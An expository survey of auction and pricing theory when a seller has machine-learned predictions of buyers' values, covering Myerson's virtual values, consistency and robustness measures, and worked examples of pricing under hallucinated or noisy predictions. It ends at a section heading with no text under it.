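# Mechanism design with machine-learned predictions of private types: Bayesian and worst-case approaches

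## Private types, prices and predictions: the background

Mechanism design, a field shared by economists and computer scientists, studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. Examples include a seller choosing an auction format and a town council that must decide where to put a library but can only ask residents where they would like it. Since about 2022, a growing literature has studied designers who can first consult a machine-learning model that estimates this private information, sometimes well and sometimes badly. Researchers disagree about how much the rules should rely on those estimates.

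### Private types and truthful mechanisms

People often have reasons to misreport private information. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), published with the economics award to Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Each values the piano at an amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. Both write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if Peter's price is higher. If both wrote down their true values, every worthwhile sale would happen. But Erika does better by asking slightly more than her value, since the only sales she loses would have earned her almost nothing. Peter likewise does better by offering slightly less than his. If each price is a linear function of that person's value, the best they can do is trade only when Peter values the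 piano at least 1/4 more than Erika does. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other trading rule recovers all the lost sales if both parties are free to walk away.

A participant's *type* is the private information that the designer would like to learn. Erika's type is a single number. For the library, a resident's type is a preferred location. *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2023) studies an auction in which bidders come and go, so a bidder's type consists of when they arrive, when they leave, and what the item is worth to them. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an outcome and, where money changes hands, payments.

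A mechanism is *truthful* if no participant can gain by misreporting their type. Designers usually also want participation to be *voluntary*, meaning that nobody expects to be worse off by taking part.

The standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey proposed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* explains the incentives with a concert ticket that is worth $100 to the bidder. Bidding $500 instead of $100 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $100 and $500, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding $80 instead of $100 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then the bidder misses the chance to buy the ticket for less than it is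 worth to them.

Looking only at truthful mechanisms sounds like a heavy restriction, yet it costs the designer nothing. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gives the reason. Take any auction, however baroque, in which bidders play strategically. The seller could instead ask each bidder for a value, work out what a bidder with that value would have done in the original auction, and do it on the bidder's behalf. The outcomes are the same, and a bidder who lied would only be misleading their own agent. Economists call this the revelation principle. (Myerson requires honesty to be best on average, given that the other bidders are honest too, whereas in Vickrey's auction it is best whatever the others do. With a single buyer the two requirements coincide.)

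### The best price when the seller has no prediction

Vickrey's auction gives the item to whoever values it most. It does not always earn the seller the most money, and with one bidder it earns nothing because there is no second bid.

Roughgarden (2016) observes in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* that, with one bidder, truthful mechanisms reduce to take-it-or-leave-it prices, possibly chosen at random. A seller who charges r collects r if the buyer's value v is at least r, and nothing otherwise. Each price is therefore ideal for exactly one value of v, and the seller will almost always wish afterwards that they had charged a different price. To compare prices, the seller needs some way of weighting the possible values.

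The *prior* is the probability distribution that the seller assumes for the buyer's value before any prediction is available. Its distribution function F(v) is the probability that the value is at most v, and its density at v is f(v). Averaged over the prior, charging a price r earns r(1 − F(r)), and the price that maximises this average is the *monopoly price*.

Suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1. Then F(v) = v, and a price of r earns r(1 − r) on average. The best price is 1/2, which the buyer accepts half the time, so expected revenue is 1/4. Myerson's paper uses the same example on a scale of 0 to 100, with a price of 50 and expected revenue of 25.

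Myerson's general result rests on a quantity that economists now call the *virtual value*:

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

The formula can be derived by considering a seller who charges v and cuts the price by a tiny amount ε. The cut gains a sale at a price of about v if the buyer's value lies just below v, which happens with probability f(v)ε. It loses ε if the buyer would have paid the old price, which happens with probability 1 − F(v). The net gain is ε[v·f(v) − (1 − F(v))]. Dividing by f(v)ε, the probability of an extra sale, gives the formula. The term after the minus sign reflects the revenue the seller loses because values are private. To sell to a buyer with value v, the seller must leave money with all buyers who value the item more, since they could pretend their value was v.

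For the uniform buyer the correction is 1 − v, so the virtual value is 2v − 1. It is negative below 1/2, where the seller does better not to sell, and zero at 1/2, the monopoly price. Integrating 2v − 1 over the values that lead to a sale, from 1/2 to 1, gives 1/4 again. The results match because, in a truthful mechanism that gives a buyer of the lowest type zero utility, expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of whoever gets the item.

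With several bidders the seller computes a virtual value for each, sells to the bidder with the highest one provided it is not negative, and charges the lowest bid that would still have won. If the bidders' values are independent and share one prior, and the virtual value rises with v, these rules amount to a second-price auction with a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which the seller will sell to a given bidder. The right reserve is the monopoly price, however many bidders there are. (Where the virtual value falls over some range, Myerson substitutes a flat stretch, a repair known as ironing.)

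A plain second-price auction with two uniform bidders earns 1/3 on average, and adding a reserve of 1/2 raises this to 5/12, by Roughgarden's figures. Even the plain auction earns more than the 1/4 that the best possible price earns on average from one buyer. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer generalized this comparison in 1996, proving that when virtual values rise with v, a second-price auction with no reserve and one extra bidder earns at least as much as the optimal auction without the extra bidder. A seller may therefore gain more from recruiting another serious buyer than from learning about the buyers already present.

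The optimal auction treats bidders differently when the seller has different priors over their values. This matters for predictions, which can give the seller a separate distribution for each bidder. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and another's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If their values are 0.7 and 1.1, their virtual values are 0.4 and 0.2, so the item goes to the first bidder, who values it less. Myerson explains that handicapping the second bidder, whose value could be higher, discourages them from bidding as if their value were low.

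If the prior is wrong, honest bidding is still optimal in Myerson's auction with purely private values, because the payment rule makes it optimal whatever the densities are. But a wrong prior can still reduce revenue. Myerson advises the seller to make the best available assessment of the probabilities, subject to the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning.

### What a prediction could add

If the seller in the uniform example has a perfect prediction of v, the seller charges v, the buyer accepts, and average revenue equals the average value, 1/2. The mechanism is still truthful as long as the buyer did not influence the prediction, because the price then does not depend on anything the buyer reports.

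A perfect prediction could raise the seller's expected revenue from 1/4 to 1/2. Half of this gain comes from selling to buyers with values below 1/2, who don't buy at the monopoly price. Those lost sales are worth 1/8 on average. The other 1/8 is surplus that buyers with values above 1/2 keep at the monopoly price. With a perfect prediction, trade is fully efficient and the buyer keeps no surplus, but revenue measures only the seller's gain.

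*Mechanism design augmented with output advice* (2024) notes that researchers generally assume predictions about participants' types, such as one estimated value per bidder. In *Auctions with Price Predictions*, Prasad, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the seller receives only an estimate of the best single price to charge everyone. They argue that this estimate is far easier to obtain when bidders are new or anonymous, though it reveals almost nothing about how demand varies between bidders.

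Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki (2025), in *Randomly Wrong Signals*, distinguish two ways a prediction can fail. *Measurement noise* is small random error around the true type. A *hallucination* is a prediction that looks plausible but is statistically independent of the true type, and the *hallucination probability*, γ, is the chance that a given prediction is a hallucination. If a buyer's value is 0.60, noise might produce a prediction of 0.58 or 0.63, while a hallucination might produce 0.21 or 0.87 and would be just as likely to do so if the value were 0.30.

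Even noise can be expensive for a seller who charges the predicted value. If the buyer's true value is 0.60, a seller who charges a predicted 0.58 loses 0.02 against the ideal, while one who charges a predicted 0.63 loses the sale and the entire 0.60. Overestimates therefore do much more damage than underestimates of the same size, and a seller with a noisy predictor has reason to charge somewhat less than the model's estimate. A small discount offers little help against hallucinations, because a hallucinated prediction can be far above the buyer's value.

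### Two ways of scoring a mechanism

A designer with a fallible predictor needs a standard for comparing mechanisms that use it. Under the Bayesian standard, the designer specifies a prior for the types and a probability distribution for the prediction's errors, and judges each mechanism by its average revenue over both. After seeing a prediction, the designer updates the prior on a type to a *posterior* distribution and looks for the mechanism with the highest expected revenue under it. This is Myerson's problem with the posterior in place of the prior, and each error's effect on revenue is weighted by its probability.

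The worst-case standard uses no probabilities and has two measures. *Consistency* is the performance the mechanism guarantees when the prediction is correct. *Robustness* is the performance it guarantees however wrong the prediction is. Both guarantees hold for every possible combination of types, so consistency is also a worst-case measure. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, adds a third criterion, often called smoothness, which bounds how much performance can deteriorate as the prediction error grows from zero.

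When the goal is to minimize cost, researchers state the guarantees as multiples of the lowest possible cost, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2022) defines them this way for the problem of locating a facility. A mechanism is α-consistent if its cost is at most α times the lowest possible cost when the prediction is correct, and β-robust if its cost is at most β times the lowest possible cost whatever the prediction.

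The natural convention for revenue is a share of the benchmark between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Prasad and colleagues and Balkanski and colleagues both use it. *Competitive Auctions with Imperfect Predictions* (Lu, Wan and Zhang, 2023) instead divides the benchmark by the revenue. It gives 2.42 as the best ratio that an auction of digital goods can guarantee without predictions, which is a share of about 0.41.

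Revenue papers often use a higher benchmark for consistency than for robustness. Suppose three bidders value an item at 100, 10 and 8. Balkanski and colleagues, who have a single item to sell, measure consistency against the highest value, 100, and robustness against the second-highest, 10. Prasad and colleagues, who have unlimited copies, measure consistency against the best revenue from any single price, which is also 100, from selling one copy to the top bidder. For robustness they count only prices at which at least two bidders buy. The best of those is 8, which brings in 24. The lower robustness benchmarks are justified because, without prior information, no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed share of one bidder's value when that value may be arbitrarily far above the rest. A consistency of 0.5 and a robustness of 0.5 can therefore mean very different amounts of revenue.

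Bayesian and worst-case scores can differ widely for the uniform buyer. With the buyer's value as the benchmark, a seller who always charges the predicted value has a consistency of 1 but a robustness of 0, because a prediction even slightly too high loses the sale. A seller who ignores the prediction and charges 1/2 earns 1/4 on average, the highest average revenue possible without a prediction, but also has a robustness of 0, because a buyer with a value of 0.4 pays nothing.

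Agrawal and colleagues object that Bayesian mechanism design offers no worst-case guarantees in general, and that learning a distribution takes a large amount of data about the specific setting. Lobel and colleagues assume that the seller knows the prior and the predictor's reliability, and they model the predictor's errors as random rather than adversarial. The two groups disagree about whether a designer should give up average performance to protect against the worst possible prediction.

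## The Bayesian view: pricing for one buyer when the error rate is known

A Bayesian seller who knows how often a predictor fails, and what its failures look like, can use Bayes' rule to update the odds on the buyer's value after each prediction and then charge the best price under the new odds. Consulting the predictor cannot lower the seller's expected revenue, because the seller can always ignore it and charge the monopoly price. Even a predictor that hallucinates four times out of five has some use.

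Lobel and colleagues worked out this best price. Until at least January 2026, they assumed that a prediction is either exactly right or a hallucination. The October 2026 version of their paper adds measurement noise, which changes the practical advice considerably.

### A model of hallucinated predictions

The buyer's value v is drawn from a prior F. With probability 1 − γ, the prediction s is informative and equals v + ε, where ε is normal measurement noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With probability γ, the prediction is a hallucination, drawn from F independently of v. The seller sees s but doesn't know which case applies. Seller and buyer both know F, γ and σ, and the seller discloses s, which rules out schemes where the buyer must trust the seller's report of the prediction.

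Drawing hallucinations from F reflects the idea that they look plausible. Suppose a model has learned what shoppers in general will pay for a coat, but its output for one shopper doesn't reflect that shopper's browsing history. The output will still be a sensible price for a coat. Lobel and colleagues cite research that found a similar failure in language models, in which a model repeats a memorized answer although the text it was given supports a different one.

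Set the noise aside for now, so that σ = 0 and an informative prediction equals the value exactly. The seller cannot spot a hallucination by its size, because the density of seeing a prediction s is f(s) whether the prediction is informative or not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hallucination given s is

γf(s) / [γf(s) + (1 − γ)f(s)] = γ

A prediction of 0.95 is therefore no more likely to be wrong than a prediction of 0.50. After seeing a prediction s, the seller assigns probability 1 − γ to the value being exactly s and probability γ to the value being a draw from the prior. The posterior probability that the value is at most v is γF(v) when v is below s, and γF(v) + (1 − γ) when v is at or above s. The jump of 1 − γ at s is called a point mass, a positive probability on a single value.

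If hallucinations had their own density g, some predictions would be more likely to be hallucinations than others. In the formula, g(s) would replace f(s) wherever f(s) is multiplied by γ, and the results below would hold with the resulting probability that s is a hallucination in place of γ. For example, suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, γ is 0.2, and hallucinations tend to be high, with density 2s. A prediction of 0.9 is then a hallucination with probability 0.31, compared with 0.05 for a prediction of 0.1.

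Lobel and colleagues relate their model to one that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, in which an unknown distribution contaminates a fraction of the data. Huber looked for estimates that would remain reliable whatever that distribution was. Lobel and colleagues specify the distribution, which makes it possible to compute a single best price. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) also assumes that a prediction is either accurate or a hallucination, but the seller does not know how likely each is.

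### Why the standard formula fails, and how ironing repairs it

Once the seller has a posterior, the obvious next step is to put it into Myerson's virtual value formula in place of the prior. For values above s, the probability that the buyer's value is higher still is γ(1 − F(v)) and the density is γf(v). The γ cancels, which leaves the same virtual value as under the prior. For values below s, the buyer's value is higher with probability 1 − γF(v), which includes the point mass, so the correction is larger. With a uniform prior, the virtual value is

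2v − 1/γ for v below s, and 2v − 1 for v above s.

Suppose the predictor hallucinates with probability γ = 0.01 and predicts 0.49. Below 0.49 the virtual value is 2v − 100, which is far below zero. Above 0.49 it is 2v − 1, which reaches zero at 1/2, so the formula gives a price of 1/2. But the seller is 99% sure that the buyer's value is 0.49, and a buyer with that value will refuse to pay 0.50. A price of 1/2 earns 0.0025 on average, because the item sells only if the prediction is a hallucination and the buyer's value is above 1/2. A price of 0.49 earns about 0.488, nearly 200 times as much.

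The mistake is to skip the point s itself. Myerson's formula divides by the density of values, which he assumed to be continuous and strictly positive, but a point mass has no density. The argument behind the formula still applies at s. It compares the gain and the loss from a tiny price cut. When the seller lowers the price from just above s to s, the probability of a sale jumps by 1 − γ, and the seller loses almost no revenue on sales that would have happened anyway. Each extra sale brings in s, so the virtual value at s is s.

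With γ = 0.8 and a prediction of 0.4, for instance, the virtual value climbs to −0.45 just below 0.4, jumps to 0.4 at the prediction, drops to −0.2 just above it, and then climbs again. Because of the drop, a seller who sold wherever the virtual value was positive would sell to a buyer with a value of 0.40 and refuse one with a value of 0.41, who would then report 0.40 instead. In a truthful mechanism, a higher value can never reduce the chance of getting the item, so the seller has to sell to both of these buyers or to neither.

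Ironing handles this by giving a whole stretch of values the same virtual value. *Optimal Auctions with General Distributions* (Skreta, 2007) describes the replacement virtual value for distributions with point masses, which Myerson's own ironing procedure does not cover. The replacement should never decrease as the value rises, and it should match the original virtual value wherever it can. Where the two differ, they should have the same average.

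Those requirements are enough to find the flat stretch for the uniform buyer by hand. It starts at s and ends at some higher value T, where it meets the rising line 2v − 1, so its height is 2T − 1. The average virtual value over the block, counting the point mass, must equal that height. After some algebra, this gives

γ(T − s)² = (1 − γ)(1 + s − 2T)

For γ = 0.8 and s = 0.4, T is about 0.61 and the height of the flat stretch is about 0.22. Since this height is positive and the virtual value below 0.4 is negative, the best price is 0.4. For s = 0.1, the height is about −0.23, which is negative, so the best price is not 0.1 but 1/2, where 2v − 1 reaches zero. In the example where the naive formula failed, the height is about 0.489, which gives the correct price of 0.49.

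Lobel and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for every prior with a continuous, positive density and a virtual value that never falls. The ironed virtual value equals the prior's virtual value above T and is flat between s and T. Below s, the seller can iron the values separately from the higher ones. The uniform prior needs no ironing there, but an exponential prior sometimes does. In 2010, Paulo Monteiro and Benar Svaiter published a general method for distributions without densities. It covers this problem in principle but requires solving infinitely many optimization problems, which the new theorem replaces with a formula.

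Without the condition on the prior, the seller cannot always treat the values on each side of the prediction separately. In one counterexample, 80% of the prior's weight sits between 0.50 and 0.52 and the rest is uniform between 0 and 1. This prior needs ironing of its own around the point mass added by a prediction of 0.53.

### When to ignore, follow or cap a prediction

For a single buyer the best mechanism is still a take-it-or-leave-it price, and the seller can also find it by comparing revenues directly. (Ironed virtual values are more useful with several bidders, where the seller has to rank them.) Take the uniform buyer again. At a price p no higher than the prediction, the buyer accepts for certain if the prediction is right, and with probability 1 − p if it is a hallucination. Expected revenue is

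(1 − γ)p + γp(1 − p) = p(1 − γp)

At a price above the prediction, the buyer accepts only if the prediction is a hallucination, so expected revenue is γp(1 − p).

Suppose γ = 0.8, so that only one prediction in five is accurate. The table gives expected revenue for three predictions and three ways of responding to them.

| Prediction | Ignore it: charge 0.5 | Follow it: charge the prediction | Charge 0.625 |
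|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.200** | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | **0.272** | 0.188 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.252 | **0.313** |

A prediction of 0.1 is not worth following because the seller would earn at most 0.1 from this buyer. The seller does better to assume the prediction is a hallucination and charge the monopoly price, which earns 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Following a prediction s earns s(1 − 0.8s), which exceeds 0.2 once s rises above 0.25.

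If the prediction is 0.4, the seller should charge 0.4. The seller collects 0.4 for certain if the prediction is right, and even if it is wrong, 0.4 is still a reasonable price for a random buyer, who accepts it 60% of the time.

Charging 0.9 would earn the most from an accurate prediction of 0.9, but a random buyer would accept that price only 10% of the time. Expected revenue, p(1 − 0.8p), peaks at p = 0.625. Beyond that point, raising the price loses more on hallucinations than it gains on accurate predictions. The seller therefore charges 0.625 whenever the prediction is above that level. This is higher than the monopoly price of 0.5 because, if a high prediction is accurate, the buyer will accept any price up to it.

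The resulting rule is to ignore predictions below 0.25 and charge 0.50, charge the predicted value when it is between 0.25 and 0.625, and charge 0.625 after any higher prediction. The price can therefore fall as the prediction rises. For example, it drops from 0.50 to 0.26 when the predicted value rises from 0.24 to 0.26.

Averaged over all predictions, the rule earns about 0.270, compared with 0.250 from ignoring every prediction and 0.233 from following every prediction. A seller who knows the predictor's error rate therefore earns about 8% more than by ignoring it, but one who trusts it completely would do better without it. More than three-quarters of the 8% gain comes from following predictions in the middle range, and the rest comes from charging 0.625 instead of 0.5 after high predictions. The buyer also gets the item slightly more often, 53% of the time instead of 50%.

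The same calculation works for any γ. The seller follows predictions above a threshold of (1 − √(1 − γ²))/(2γ) and caps the price at 1/(2γ). If γ is 0.5 or less, the cap is at least 1, so the seller follows every prediction above the threshold. As γ approaches 1, the threshold and the cap both approach 1/2, so the price approaches the monopoly price whatever the model predicts.

When the predictor is very reliable or nearly useless, hedging earns the seller little more than the better of two simple policies, following every prediction or ignoring them all. With γ = 0.2, the best rule earns 0.435, and following every prediction earns 0.433. The advantage is greatest at γ = 0.75, where the best rule earns 0.279 and both simple policies earn 0.250.

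### Following very high predictions again

For some priors there is a fourth regime, in which the seller stops capping the price and follows the very highest predictions. This never happens with the uniform prior, because p(1 − γp) keeps falling after its single peak. Lobel and colleagues illustrate the regime with the Beta(1,2) prior, whose density is 2(1 − v), so low values are the most common and values near 1 are very rare. The monopoly price is 1/3.

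With γ = 0.77, the seller ignores predictions below about 0.14 and sets the price equal to the prediction from there up to about 0.56. The price then stays at 0.56 until the prediction reaches about 0.88, above which the seller again sets the price equal to the prediction.

The seller drops the cap when the prediction is high enough because the possible loss from doing so is limited. At a price of 0.56, sales to buyers with hallucinated predictions bring in about 0.084 on average, and the seller cannot lose more than that by charging more. The gain from accurate predictions keeps growing across the range of values, in proportion to the gap between the prediction and 0.56. At a prediction of 0.80, charging the predicted value would gain 0.055 from accurate predictions and lose 0.059 from hallucinated ones, so the seller keeps the cap. At 0.95, the gain is 0.090 and the loss is 0.082, so the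 seller drops it.

The fourth regime adds very little revenue here. For this prior it exists only when γ is between 0.75 and 0.80. At γ = 0.77, predictions above 0.88 occur 1.4% of the time, and following them instead of capping adds less than 0.0003 to average revenue.

Lobel and colleagues prove that there are at most four regimes if the prior's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The uniform, normal and exponential densities are all log-concave. Under this condition, revenue from prices up to the prediction can rise, fall and rise again as the price increases, but cannot then fall again. So once the seller has gone back to following predictions, there is no later peak at which to cap the price. Priors with two clusters of buyers can produce more than four regimes. For example, a mixture of three parts Beta(4,6), which peaks at 0.375, and one part Beta(4,1),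 which is concentrated near 1, gives five regimes, including a second cap.

The assumption that γ is the same for every buyer may also be wrong, because a model usually has less training data about rare values and may hallucinate more often there. In an appendix, Lobel and colleagues let the hallucination probability at each value be inversely proportional to the prior density at that value, with γ as its maximum. Rare values then produce hallucinations more often, but fewer buyers have them, and the two effects cancel exactly. As a result, when a prediction is a hallucination, the buyer's true value is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, whatever the prior.

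The posterior is still a point mass mixed with a smooth distribution, so the earlier theorem applies. The seller still ignores the prediction, follows it or caps the price, but the cap now depends on the prediction and can go down as well as up. With a two-humped prior on values from 0.1 to 0.9 and a maximum hallucination probability γ of 0.95, the seller ignores predictions below 0.13 and caps the price for predictions from 0.49 to 0.62 and from 0.83 to 0.90. With a single-humped prior that has very thin tails, almost no buyer has a value rare enough to matter, so the average hallucination probability is about 0.25% of the maximum and the seller follows nearly every prediction.

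That comparison suggests some caution about describing a predictor only by its worst-case hallucination rate, because two predictors with the same maximum rate can deserve very different amounts of trust. For the two-humped prior, a constant γ equal to the average rate gives prices fairly close to the best ones.

### Adding measurement noise

Even informative predictions are rarely exact. If noise is the only problem (γ = 0 and σ > 0), the classical advice is to shrink predictions towards the average, because an unusually high prediction probably includes a positive error and an unusually low one a negative error. Accordingly, in the calculations that Lobel and colleagues report for the Beta(1,2) prior, the best price is above the prediction when the prediction is low and below it when the prediction is high.

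Under shrinkage, a higher prediction never leads to a lower price. With hallucinations, however, the best price drops sharply where the seller stops ignoring predictions and starts following them, and shrinkage can't reproduce that drop. A seller therefore needs to know more than a predictor's average error to set prices, because frequent small errors and occasional large ones can have the same average but require different pricing.

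When both kinds of error are present, the posterior is smooth again and Myerson's method works, but the seller has to compute the best price numerically for each prediction. The resulting pricing rule looks like a rounded version of the noise-free rule. The noise-free rule is much simpler to write down, since it needs only the monopoly price, the cap and at most three thresholds. It would be convenient if the seller could use it and ignore a little noise.

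Unfortunately, even a slight overestimate loses the sale, and half of all informative predictions are overestimates, however small the noise. Lobel and colleagues prove that, as σ shrinks towards zero, the shortfall from the best achievable revenue does not vanish. It stays at or above

((1 − γ)/2) × (the integral of v·f(v) over the predictions that the seller follows)

For the uniform buyer with γ = 0.8, the seller follows predictions between 0.25 and 0.625, and the expression comes to 0.016. Revenue drops from 0.270 to about 0.254, which removes most of the gain over ignoring the predictor. In the middle range of predictions, where most of that gain arose, the seller would now earn slightly more by charging 0.5.

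Noise reduces revenue more when the predictor is more reliable, because the seller follows it more often. With γ = 0.3, the noise-free rule earns 0.403 without noise but only about 0.229 with an arbitrarily small amount of noise, which is less than the 0.250 a seller can earn with no predictor.

The remedy is to charge a little less than the prediction. Lobel and colleagues subtract a buffer τ wherever the noise-free rule follows the prediction, and leave the monopoly price and the cap alone, since those prices do not move when the prediction shifts slightly. Their suggested buffer is

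τ = σ√(2 log(b/σ))

where b is the highest possible value and log is the natural logarithm. With b = 1 and σ = 0.01, the buffer is 0.030, or about three standard deviations. The noise exceeds it roughly once in 800 predictions, so the seller gives up 0.03 on each of these sales and almost never loses one by overshooting.

The logarithm arises because overestimates cost the seller more than underestimates. As the noise gets smaller, a lost sale costs more relative to the buffer, so the seller should set a buffer of more standard deviations. At σ = 0.001 the buffer is 3.7 standard deviations, but only about 0.004 in money.

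For the uniform buyer with γ = 0.8 and σ = 0.01, the noise-free rule earns about 0.253 without the buffer and about 0.266 with it, so the buffer recovers most of the revenue lost to noise.

Lobel and colleagues also prove a general bound. If the prior has a smooth log-concave density that never exceeds f̄, and the buffer is at most half the width of the narrowest pricing regime, the buffered rule earns within

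(2 + 11·b·f̄) × τ

of the best possible revenue under noise. The proof adds up the ways in which the buffered rule can fall short. Noise larger than the buffer costs at most τ on average. Predictions that land within τ of a threshold, where noise might put the buyer in the wrong regime, cost at most 8·b·f̄·τ. Lowering the price on the predictions that the seller follows costs at most (1 + b·f̄)τ. The remaining 2·b·f̄·τ covers the fact that noise slightly alters how often each prediction occurs.

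Since τ goes to zero with σ, the bound shows that the buffered rule becomes optimal as the noise disappears. The bound is much less informative at ordinary noise levels. For the uniform buyer it equals 13τ, which is 0.39 at σ = 0.01, more than the seller's entire revenue. The noise would have to be about 25 times smaller for the bound to guarantee that the seller keeps any of the 0.020 that the predictor is worth at γ = 0.8.

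The evidence for realistic noise comes from simulations. Lobel and colleagues fix γ at 0.3 and try a uniform prior, a Beta(5,1) prior with most values near the top of the range, and a truncated lognormal prior with a long upper tail. The unbuffered rule loses substantial revenue in all three cases, even when σ is tiny. With a buffer tuned numerically to each prior and noise level, the rule comes within 10 to 15% of the best possible revenue.

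Whether a shortfall of 10 to 15% is acceptable depends on how good the predictor is. At γ = 0.3, an exact predictor raises the uniform seller's revenue by about 60%, so a simple rule that falls 10 to 15% short is still well worth using. At γ = 0.8, the predictor adds only 8%, so a 10% shortfall would leave the seller worse off than charging 1/2 to everyone. In that case, the seller would do better to compute the best price numerically for each prediction.

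## The Bayesian view with several bidders: reserve prices and choosing whom to admit

When several people want the item, a seller who asks one of them for too much may still sell to another. This changes how much the seller should trust a high prediction. Having several bidders also lets the seller use predictions to decide who may bid.

### Why predictions make identical bidders unequal

Lobel and colleagues allow each bidder a separate prior, prediction and hallucination probability, and assume that the bidders' values are independent. They first ignore measurement noise and prove that the seller should run Myerson's optimal auction using each bidder's ironed virtual value under the posterior. As with one buyer, the ironed virtual value has three parts. For a uniform prior, it is 2v − 1/γ below the prediction s, a constant 2T − 1 from s to the threshold T, and 2v − 1 from T upwards.

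Suppose bidders A and B have values that are uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.8 for both. Before the predictions are made, the two bidders are interchangeable. The model then predicts 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. T is now about 0.95 for A and 0.54 for B, and equal bids from the two no longer count equally.

| Bid | Virtual value for A (predicted 0.9) | Virtual value for B (predicted 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
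| 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

If A bids 0.7 and B bids 0.6, B wins and pays 0.575, the lowest bid that would have beaten A. B's bid of 0.6 shows that the prediction of 0.3 was a hallucination, so the seller treats B as an ordinary draw from the prior. But it handicaps A's lower bids because, before the bids came in, there was at least a one-in-five chance that A's value was 0.9. If A could win at a low price by bidding 0.7, A could do the same with a value of 0.9, and the seller would lose revenue.

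Truthful bidding is still best for each bidder, whatever the others do.

### Four ways to set personal reserves

This auction is awkward to run because the seller needs a separate formula for each bidder and must invert one of them to find the payment. Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices*, add that outsiders find it counterintuitive when the highest bid loses. They study second-price auctions that rank bidders by their bids and vary only the reserve from bidder to bidder.

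An *eager* auction first drops everyone who bid below their personal reserve, then runs a second-price auction among the rest. The winner pays the higher of their own reserve and the best remaining rival bid. A *lazy* auction can sell only to the highest bidder, and the item goes unsold if that bidder bid below their reserve.

Lobel and colleagues use the eager version because, they say, it earns at least as much as the lazy one for any reserves. The theorem they cite, by Paes Leme and colleagues, is narrower. It states that, with independent bidders, the best eager reserves earn at least as much as the best lazy reserves. With the same reserves, the lazy auction can earn more. For example, if three bidders bid 7, 5 and 3 against reserves of 2, 6 and 1, the lazy auction collects 5, while the eager auction drops the second bidder and collects 3.

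Lobel and colleagues compare four rules for the reserves:

- Ignore the predictions and set every reserve at the monopoly price.
- Set each bidder's reserve equal to that bidder's prediction.
- Set each reserve at the price that would be best if that bidder were the only buyer.
- Use the one-buyer prices, but for the bidders with the k highest predictions, raise the reserve to the prediction whenever the prediction is higher. Lobel and colleagues call this the *k-uncapped* rule.

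The one-buyer reserves are 0.625 for A, where the cap applies, and 0.3 for B. The 1-uncapped rule removes the cap from A, whose prediction is higher, so A's reserve rises to 0.9 and B's stays at 0.3. The table shows the seller's revenue from two pairs of bids, and the seller's expected revenue given the predictions.

| Rule | Reserves (A, B) | A bids 0.7, B bids 0.4 | A bids 0.9, B bids 0.4 | Average revenue |
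|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore predictions | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.426 |
| Reserve equals prediction | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.416 |
| One-buyer price | 0.625, 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.448 |
| 1-uncapped | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.416 |
| Optimal auction | none | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.452 |

When A bids 0.7, the one-buyer reserves admit A, who wins and pays 0.625. The 1-uncapped reserves exclude A, and B gets the item for 0.3. When A bids 0.9, A wins under both rules but pays 0.275 more without the cap. At γ = 0.8 high predictions are usually wrong, so the cap helps, and the one-buyer reserves earn 99% of the optimum.

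### Why the one-buyer price can lose revenue

If the predictor is instead better, with γ = 0.6, A's one-buyer price rises to 0.833. This price is now too low as a reserve, since it earns the seller 0.542 on average, while a reserve of 0.9 earns 0.547.

The eager auction does better with a higher reserve for A because it ranks bidders by their bids. The optimal auction also accepts A from 0.833 upwards, but A wins only if its virtual value exceeds B's, whereas in the eager auction A wins with any bid that meets its reserve and exceeds B's. For bids between 0.833 and 0.9, A's virtual value is at most 0.13, while selling to B alone at a price of 0.3 would bring in 0.246 on average. The seller therefore does better to exclude A in that range and sell to B. Raising A's reserve partly makes up for not comparing virtual values.

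At γ = 0.8, A's virtual value averages 0.275 between the cap and the prediction, more than the 0.228 that B alone would bring in, so excluding A is a mistake. For these two predictions, the cap loses more revenue than it gains once γ falls below about 0.67.

In simulations by Lobel and colleagues, too, one-buyer reserves did well when hallucinations were common but often earned less than reserves set equal to the predictions when hallucinations were rare. A seller who knows γ can choose k accordingly.

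For two bidders with the same prior, Lobel and colleagues prove that the 1-uncapped rule never earns less on average than setting reserves equal to predictions, whatever the two predictions are. They hold one bidder's value fixed, so the other faces a single price, the higher of that bidder's own reserve and the rival's qualifying bid. They then check case by case that switching to the 1-uncapped reserves never lowers the expected revenue from that price.

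The two rules coincide for predictions of 0.9 and 0.3, but not for 0.9 and 0.1. With γ = 0.8, the 1-uncapped rule ignores the prediction of 0.1 and sets B's reserve at 0.5, which earns more from B whenever A drops out. The theorem does not cover the comparison with one-buyer reserves, which earn more in the example above.

### How close the simple auctions come to the optimum

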